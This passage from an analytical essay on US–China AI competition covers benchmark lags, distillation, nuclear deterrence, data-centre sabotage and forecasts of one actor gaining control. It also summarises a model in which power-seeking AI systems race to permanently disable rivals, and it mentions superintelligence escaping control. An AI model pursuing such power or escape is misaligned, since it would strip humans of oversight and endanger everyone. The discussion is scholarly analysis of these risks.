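Much of this growth came from changes to the tests. Between July and September, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 60 to 50 and Kimi K3's fell from 57 to 44, so the gap between them grew from 3 points to 6. Newer American models account for the other 3 points of growth. In October, Artificial Analysis began basing most of the index on private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth in the world on that version, although Qi says it had ranked fourth on the previous one.

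Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it includes harder and longer tasks. Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers train harder for the public tests. If so, the summer figures made China look closer than it was.

### The leading American companies

A gap between countries can hide large gaps between companies. The table applies Epoch's rule to each company's best model on the list of 1 September 2026.

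| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 (within one point) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.8 |

Only two companies held the American lead over China. Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the front than Moonshot, though they had much better access to chips.

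Google caught up quickly, at least on another index. Artificial Analysis reported on 28 October that Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each.

No company had kept an unbroken lead before that either. Of the 13 models that set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Anthropic passed OpenAI's April 2026 record after 47 days, and had always been less than three months behind earlier in the year. The head of either company would therefore have had at least one rival with a comparable public model, which supports the reply to the final-period argument. But both companies are subject to the same government, so someone who controlled that government might be able to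 control both.

### What public scores leave out

Companies use their best models before they release them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not in its final form. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and scaling01 estimates that it would score 161 on Epoch's index. The best public model in late February scored about 156. Anthropic may therefore have been about four months ahead of anything the public could use.

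The usual method measures a follower's lag from when the leader passed the follower's present level, so Kimi K3's measured lag takes no account of Mythos Preview. Partners who might have to resist a leader also need to know how long they will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it and more than a year after Anthropic's staff first had it. This forecast has a 90 per cent range of roughly 9 to 14 months after the announcement, and its central estimate is about twice the backward-looking lag.

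Published models are not always available either. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's index by four points but was "currently unavailable". A court, a rival government or a customer that wanted the best AI help had to use a weaker model, while Anthropic presumably still had Fable 5.

The clearest evidence about unreleased systems is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026. Each company said that, while testing unreleased models, it had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed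 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Nobody could have learned of this ability from a public index. A company that kept such a discovery secret might have been able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures, and its partners would not have known to prepare. But two companies made such discoveries, so neither had the ability to itself. The statement doesn't make clear how far apart the discoveries were or whether they concerned the same weakness, and nobody outside China can rule out that a Chinese developer has found something similar.

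Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a developer can run. If two developers have equally good models but the second has ten times as much computing power, the second can run ten times as many copies to work on weapons, research or persuasion. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though it says the Chinese figure probably leaves out a good deal of state funding.

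Moonshot came close to the American scores partly by building a very large model, Kimi K3, and letting it work for longer, which is harder to do on a large scale with few chips. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far above the $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a test of longer office tasks, it took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5.

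### Chips, copying and automated research

The US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips. They had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely.

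Suppose a Chinese company releases a major model every six months, and each model is 4.4 months behind the front on the day of release. The company's lag then rises to 10.4 months just before the next release and averages 7.4 months. If it released only once a year, with each model still 4.4 months behind at release, the lag would peak at 16.4 months and average 10.4. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between its releases. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns at the front.

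American companies are also trying to stop rivals from training models on the answers of better ones, a practice known as distillation. According to Qi, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, from about 24,000 accounts, to teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies have not publicly confirmed all the details, and no one outside them knows how much the copying helped. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a White House adviser said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, so distilling Fable 5 can hardly explain most of Kimi K3's ability, though Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models.

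AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gaps much further, as Sytsma's simulations suggested. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Qi, who reports the estimate, says METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI was probably the main cause but could not rule out others.

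Researchers disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the conclusion assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had argued that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal. Experiments still need chips, so twice as many ideas may not bring twice as much progress if there aren't enough chips to test them.

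Public scores show no such acceleration. The record on Epoch's index rose in a fairly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, and on 1 September 2026 it was nearly three points below that line. Either progress had not sped up across the industry, or companies were keeping more of it private.

### Seven months at a faster pace

A fixed gap matters more when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, seven months would bring as much progress as 70 months, or almost six years, do now. That would be a far bigger advantage than seven months is today, though it would not necessarily win a war.

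Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Before companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, the best score on Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year, so seven months of progress amounted to 3.5 points. The score has since risen by 14 points a year, which makes seven months of progress about 8 points. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that China was fewer months behind than before "but the months are denser now".

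The lag might change. It stays at seven months if the follower also speeds up tenfold, seven months after the leader does. But as Kokotajlo realised, a lead in ideas is different from a lead in time. A follower who managed to stay 8 points behind would trail by only three weeks at the tenfold pace.

The worst case for the follower is that only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and then works at ten times the old pace for a year, while the follower keeps to the old pace. The leader would make ten years of ordinary progress in that year, and the follower would then need about 9.6 years to reach the leader's new level. But the usual measure, the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, would put the lag at only 11.5 months. Partners who watched that figure would see a smaller gap than China's 14 months in 2024, and might not realise how little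 time they had left to act.

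## Whether a leading state could escape retaliation by its rivals

A country that has fallen years behind in AI can still destroy the leading country's cities if its nuclear weapons work. Russia and China have a way to punish the United States that doesn't depend on how good their AI models are or how fast their economies grow. To escape that punishment, an American government would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons before launch, intercept nearly all of them after launch, or combine the two.

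### How little can go wrong

Nuclear powers spread their weapons among silos, trucks, aircraft and submarines so that some will survive a surprise attack. An attacker has to find all of them, including submarines deep in the ocean, and hit them at about the same time. It could also try to disable the command systems that carry the order to fire. But as James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), disabling those systems would work only for a while. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government.

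Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and each has the same chance of getting through, whatever happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each weapon before launch | Chance of intercepting each survivor | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 87% |
| 99% | 90% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 2% |

In a real attack, failures would come in clusters. One missed submarine could launch dozens of warheads, while one successful hack might disable many missiles at once. Still, an attack that would count as a triumph in any other war could easily end with the attacker losing a city.

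The risk a leader would accept depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose, on the payoff scale used earlier, that a fair share of the world is worth 3 a round, control of all of it 100, and life after a nuclear attack on the leader's own cities −1,000. A very patient leader would then strike only if the chance of retaliation were below about 9 per cent. A ruler who expected to survive the war in a bunker, and cared little about the people outside it, might put the same attack at −100 and accept a chance of nearly 50 per cent.

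### The case that AI could do it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to disarm everyone else with little harm to itself. On this view, that state would first widen its lead by automating AI research, then use its AI systems to invent and build weapons.

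Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might undo nuclear deterrence. It might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide in it, or pinpoint every mobile missile launcher. It might generate deceptions so elaborate that a rival couldn't tell what was happening until too late. It might also make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Robot factories could help by building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, a possibility Amadori and colleagues also note.

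People who think a leading state could escape retaliation sometimes cite the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology a few decades better than Iraq's destroyed a very large army in a ground war of about 100 hours. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a year or two, a state with a lead of a year or two might gain a similar advantage. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could miss some Iraqi tanks without risking nuclear retaliation.

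### The case that it probably couldn't

Fearon argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work the first time, in an operation nobody could rehearse. AI might produce better simulations of the strike, but the attacker would have little way of knowing whether they were right, because there have been no real nuclear wars of this kind to check them against.

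The defender can also make the problem harder cheaply, by adding decoys and moving its launchers at random. It could even keep submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia, where enemy vessels can't follow them. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a state can deliver bombs without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, partly, Fearon thinks, because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities in advance.

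To protect the order to fire, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. AI might find ways to break the encryption, but even a very intelligent eavesdropper couldn't work out the codes if they are truly random and never used twice, though a spy could still steal the tables.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage will be possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) in support, along with forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even a state with sole access to powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

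Some people think this way of reasoning underestimates superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that our guesses about whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas' guesses about how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI can do anything consistent with physics, we can't reason about policy at all. He prefers to ask what no amount of intelligence could do, such as predict how a coin will land when a general tosses it in a private room. But he accepts that AI able to control the minds of a rival's leaders or officers would change everything.

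I find no single capability on these lists impossible to counter, but countermeasures take time. A country can send its mobile launchers out of their bases within hours, while developing a new kind of torpedo takes years. If AI sped up weapons research enough, the leading state might have a short period in which its new sensors worked and its rival had not yet countered them. To exploit that period, it would have to start a nuclear war with equipment never used in one.

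### Betrayals too small for a nuclear war

Even if a rival's nuclear weapons survive, it can use them to punish only the gravest offences. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches because the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. That is why North Korea's bombs make an invasion to remove Kim Jong Un far too dangerous.

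A state will take very large risks to avoid conquest, but much smaller ones to punish a leading state for breaking a promise to share the profits from AI or for starting to dictate the terms of trade. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for a lesser kind of advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A leading state with this advantage could get away with a great deal, provided it never demanded anything its rivals would risk the destruction of their cities to refuse.

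### A rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a leading state would face rivals with AI of their own, not the present-day armies that arguments for dominance tend to assume. In their example, AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but no single step need give the leader dominance over a rival one level behind. In that case, a state could not dominate its rivals just by reaching a particular level first. It would need a very long lead.

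Rivals a few months behind, as China's developers were in 2026 on most estimates, have ways to keep the lead from growing long enough for the leading state to escape retaliation. One way is to steal its models. A rival that copies a finished model catches up at once, if it has the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level could withstand the best-resourced spies of a major state, and they put AI companies at about level two or three.

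How much a rival gains from stealing AI models depends on how often it succeeds. If the leader gains ten levels a year and a rival that can't improve the models itself steals the latest one every six months, the rival is never more than five levels behind. If the leader tightens its security after the first theft, the rival is ten levels behind a year later. Stealing a model also doesn't give the rival robot factories. That matters less if military strength depends mainly on the number of weapons and progress in robotics remains slow, because the leader then can't quickly turn better AI into a better army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether AI that improves its own algorithms could produce a decisive lead anyway.

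### Punishing the leader in advance

Rivals who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it while they still can, as Powell showed with a model of shifting power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that rivals might attack data centres, power stations, chip factories, the models themselves, or the people who build them. The attacks could range from barely noticeable sabotage to missiles. A state that already had the best AI might also attack, to keep others from catching up.

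Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could keep the peace. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would know this, none would try. A rival would start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as blackmailing an insider to tamper with training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

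Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is roughly the situation already: states can deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects, because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. States could make deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of attack, putting data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. Hendrycks and colleagues even recommend that states promise not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

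Critics doubt that sabotage would be so dependable. Rendall and colleagues cite several, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis, who thinks the proposal needs changes before it can deter anyone. One difficulty is that rivals have to notice the project in time. If they have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and disabling it, a two-year project has an 8 per cent chance of escaping, while a six-month project has a 53 per cent chance. By shortening projects, automated research could therefore weaken the threat of sabotage when rivals most needed it.

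The leading state can also threaten to retaliate, though Mueller sees problems with this too. If the sabotage is covert, the leading state may not know whom to retaliate against. And a rival that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI projects if the leading state lost its more advanced ones.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect that rivals would hold back. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb, but didn't. It did, however, risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly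 and rapidly improving itself.

The threat of sabotage gives a leader a reason to behave well only if good behaviour prevents the attack. A rival that attacks any project capable of producing a decisive advantage will hit a leader who means to share power as hard as one who doesn't. Such attacks may stop either leader from getting the advantage, but they give neither a reason to keep a promise. Inspections could change this if they let rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones and leave the ordinary ones alone.

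### Racing when both sides would rather not

Game theorists often model the contest between the United States and China as a choice between racing and holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the version that supporters of racing have in mind, which is another prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then argue that a race would be so dangerous that 1 is a fairer payoff than 2 when both race.

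They intend these numbers only to show the order of the outcomes, and they don't repeat the game. Repeating it with the threat of permanent punishment shows the effect of their correction. If a race is worth 2 to each side, states hold back when the discount factor δ is at least one-half. If it is worth 1, δ only has to be at least one-third, because the punishment for racing is worse.

The possibility of permanent victory changes this, as it did in the earlier games. Suppose a state that starts racing gets 4 in the first round, then either wins permanently and keeps getting 4 each round, or fails and is stuck in a race forever. With δ at 0.9, racing is the better choice if its chance of winning is above 44 per cent when a race is worth 2 per round, or 63 per cent when a race is worth 1. So the dangers of a race deter a state that expects its rival to keep up much more than one that is confident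 of leaving its rival behind.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for superintelligence escaping everyone's control. In their model, a state that pauses develops it safely, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both sides. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

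In a simplified example, two states are equally capable, and one that races always beats one that pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races alone, it gets 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe, so pausing is better once a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. But if the other side is racing, a state that pauses loses and the danger remains. Above that threshold, both states prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

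The paper finds three other situations. In one, both states pause even though they don't trust each other. In another, both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In the third, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

Sharing power makes a pause easier in this model. If the loser gets a payoff of 0.3 instead of nothing, a pause in the example requires a catastrophe only about 1.3 times as bad as a win is good. Yet the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are almost level, which is also when each has the best chance of punishing the other later, so the rivals best able to punish each other after the technology arrives may also be the most likely to rush it.

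Roussel and colleagues also cite a model by Abraham and co-authors that adds the profits states earn along the way and their beliefs about how soon the technology will arrive. Early profits could matter a great deal, because a state that pauses gives them up at once, while the catastrophe it hopes to avoid may be years away or never happen.

### Promises from a state that may not need to keep them

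Rivals would have less reason to attack if they believed the leading state would leave them alone. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made it easy to do so. They call such a policy "restraint". They also point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about future ones, which is the central difficulty in the final-period argument.

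Breaking a public promise usually damages a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have a downside, because ruling the world as a tyrant is less attractive than leading it as an admired and prosperous country, but they doubt this would be enough to make the promise believable.

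A leading state's good conduct today is poor evidence of how it will behave later, because both its power and its intentions could change. In what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, the state becomes so much stronger that the penalties that now restrain it no longer matter. A trillion-dollar penalty is enormous today but might be trivial after AI had multiplied the economy many times over. In the type-shift problem, the state's intentions change. A new president might be more aggressive than the one who made the state's promises, or the same president might begin to want domination once it became possible.

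Patell and Guest show why a leader cannot make itself credible by giving something up, such as an expensive weapons programme. Suppose a peace in which the leader gains its advantage and leaves the rival alone is worth 0 to both sides, and a preventive war is worth −3 to each. Domination would be worth −20 to the rival, 10 to an aggressive leader and 0 to a restrained one.

To avoid the war, the restrained leader would give up as much as 3, and the aggressive one as much as 13, because peace also gives the aggressive leader the chance to win 10 later. The aggressive leader will therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one is willing to make, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of leader it faces. Spreading the sacrifice over many years doesn't help if the leader has to make it regardless of how it behaves.

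If a penalty falls only on a leader who attacks, and is more than 10, even an aggressive leader does better by leaving the rival alone. The rival then no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces, though it still can't tell.

Patell and Guest suggest creating such a penalty by putting assets in escrow, which means handing them to a third party that returns them only if the leader keeps its word. The timing of the return is a problem, since the leader could wait until it had the assets back and then attack. One answer is to leave them in escrow indefinitely, in a form the leader can still use. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the deposit would have to be very large, and a leader strong enough to crush a rival might also be able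 to take the chips back by force, though it would at least have to attack two places at once.

The other possibility is for the leader to remove its own option of attacking, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that refuses to help conquer another country, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every powerful system they knew about and be satisfied there were no secret ones. Even then, a harmless-looking system might invent something that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

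More ordinary measures would be weaker but easier to start. For example, Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might involve no service members and end sooner.

### Why doubt can help

Reassuring rivals looks hardest when they are sure that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain, and so easier to reassure.

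In the example, the rival loses 3 by attacking now and 20 if the United States later dominates it, so it should wait as long as it puts the chance of being dominated below 15 per cent. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it. If it also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use the advantage, the chance of being dominated is 20 per cent and it attacks. If it puts the chance of use at 50 per cent instead, the chance of being dominated is 12.5 per cent and it waits. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of use to below 15 per cent to prevent an attack.

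The leader may not have to reassure its rivals forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to trust the leader only for those five years. The leader could place assets in escrow that it couldn't recover until some time after reaching a given level of AI. This could cover that period and give both sides a chance to negotiate something more permanent.

### From heads of state to heads of companies

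Patell and Guest write mainly about the American government, although companies are building the AI. They argue that the government may buy what the companies make or become more closely involved with them. Foreign governments may also treat a company as part of the state whether or not it is. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. A chief executive whose company seemed close to a decisive advantage could therefore provoke foreign sabotage even without any agreement with Washington.

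The threat of nuclear retaliation is a much weaker restraint on a chief executive seizing power within the United States than on a country trying to rule the world. No foreign government would start a nuclear war because a chief executive had deceived a board or ignored an American court. If the chief executive then took over the American government, its nuclear weapons would protect the new ruler from foreign armies, just as North Korea's protect Kim Jong Un, and would make it very dangerous for outsiders to rescue the country's citizens.

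The type-shift problem is probably also worse for a company head. A change in government policy usually has to go through many people, whereas one person in command of obedient AI could change course overnight. Spending on safety wouldn't prove good intentions, because a chief executive planning to seize power would also want AI that reliably followed instructions.

Escrow might work better inside a country than between countries, at least at first, because a working state has authority over both parties. A company could give several independent bodies the power to shut off its largest data centres, and a court could order them to use it. That would deter the company's chief executive only until the company could run without those data centres, or until the chief executive controlled the bodies and the court.

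Between nuclear powers, a rival's doubts about the leading state's plans are useful because they discourage a preventive war. Doubt can be harmful at home, because a board or legislature that is unsure whether a chief executive is planning to seize power is likely to do nothing, and it may have lost the means to act by the time it is sure.

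## Forecasts and wargames on decisive and shared outcomes

A leader thinking of breaking a promise would want to know how likely one actor is to end up in control, but very few people have published an estimate. Large surveys of experts have mostly asked about related matters, such as how many developers will be able to build the best AI.

### An estimate with three outcomes

An essay on an online forum gives explicit probabilities for how the contest between nuclear powers over superintelligence will end. It puts a unipolar outcome at about 17 per cent, a multipolar one at 25 per cent, and existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, at 58 per cent.

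| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of then avoiding catastrophe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

Excluding catastrophe, this means 40 per cent unipolar and 60 per cent multipolar. Shared power is more likely only because the author expects a project that races for dominance to take less care over safety. If both kinds of attempt were equally safe, the unipolar share would be 67 per cent.

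The essay gives reasons for these inputs but no data or model to support them. The arithmetic also assumes that every attempt at dominance succeeds unless it ends in catastrophe. But in one of the essay's stories, rivals discover a secret project and force the leading state to join a shared one. If a third of the attempts that avoided catastrophe ended like that, the split would be 27 per cent unipolar and 73 per cent multipolar.

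The essay's 60 per cent chance of a multipolar outcome is not the chance that someone could still punish a leader. A multipolar outcome requires only that no nation gain a decisive advantage before the end of this century, so it includes worlds in which one person has seized control of a whole country. Rather inconsistently, the essay also includes a scenario in which a state gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up, although nobody could have punished that state's leaders for keeping it.

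### Attack, defence and delay

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of the same question in *The Polarity Problem*. Their actors are power-seeking AI systems, but much of the logic would apply to a person who commanded one. The first system prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later and prepares a defence. The outcome is unipolar if

A < L + D,

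where A is the time the attack takes to prepare, D is the time the defence takes, and L is how far the rival lags behind.

Suppose the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 3. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack finishes on day 30. If each figure is slightly uncertain, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3 per cent. With a 60-day lag, a 6-day attack and a 3-day defence, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean these as illustrations. Their figure of at least 92 per cent is also an illustration, based on made-up probabilities for which of the three times is longest.

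The results depend heavily on the assumed lag. The 0.3 per cent chance assumes that the lag has a standard deviation of 3 days. If it were 15 days, the chance would be about 22 per cent. With a lag of seven months, China's recent average, the model predicts a unipolar outcome unless an attack takes over seven months longer than a defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will often be quicker to prepare than defences. In cyber conflict, an attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed, though a defender who spends enough may find most flaws. In a fuller version of the model, the attacker also weighs the consequences of failure, such as lost trade or retaliation.

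Extra rivals make an attack less attractive. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 33 per cent chance of defeating all five, if the chances are independent. An attacker that isn't sure it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself. But the model covers a single clash and leaves out bargaining, so it can't show whether partners would keep punishing the attacker or forgive it after a year.

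A blog post from January 2026 contrasts a world under one supreme AI with a world of many AIs in rough balance, and leans towards expecting the second, though it gives no probability. It estimates that training a new model takes about three to six months, so a seven-month lead would allow only one or two rounds of self-improvement unless AI learned to improve itself without retraining. Even a leader that kept growing faster might face a coalition, as the strongest player in a computer strategy game often does. However, players of such games can usually see who is winning, and they risk nothing by joining the fight.

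### What the surveys asked

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. As Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 46 per cent expected that in 2035 the ability to build the most advanced AI would be concentrated, and 54 per cent expected that it would be widely spread.

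The survey defined "concentrated" as two or three capable actors, so it did not cover control by one. Two or three independent developers could still punish one another, so in that sense both camps were predicting a multipolar world. The question was also about who could build advanced AI, which is different from who could resist its owner, since dozens of developers might all answer to two governments.

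Only 10 per cent of respondents placed themselves near the midpoint of the scale, so the average represents neither group's view well. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power while the other expects cheaper methods. Answers also differed by age, with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group.

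Other answers are more directly relevant to who could punish a leader. Three-quarters of respondents expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments, and only 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. More than 60 per cent thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company would concentrate the technology further.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that collects more precise forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Individual experts' uncertainty accounts for about as much of the variation in their forecasts as disagreement between experts does. The published highlights of LEAP's surveys on AI research, timelines and major risks contain no question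 about one person, company or state gaining control.

The closest question, from a May and June 2026 survey covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about democracy. The median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly, but expected hardly any change without that condition. If all eight countries were equally at risk, the forecast would imply at least a 6 per cent chance for the United States. But even in an authoritarian country, a party or an army may still be able to punish the ruler by removing them.

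In Sytsma's simulations, the main route to an overwhelming lead was automated research speeding up AI progress. In a 2025 pilot survey about such a speed-up, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether, before 2029, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The measure combined growth in computing power with better methods. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

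When the two groups imagined AI outperforming people on month-long research projects, their medians moved closer together, to 20.5 and 18 per cent. They remained far apart on the likelihood of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Superforecasters put every such event below 0.5 per cent, while the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent. METR warns that with so few people, some of these averages are fragile. The survey also had no question about whether a leader's rivals would speed up too.

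### How good the forecasters have been

LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

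Similarly, the median expert forecast in a spring 2026 survey was that, by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

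In that same survey, the median expert thought that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050, if it arrived this century. The forum essay gives a much earlier date for superintelligence, with a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2031. The experts' past errors are a reason to take early dates more seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about who will be in control, because faster progress could help a leader pull further ahead of its rivals or help the rivals catch up.

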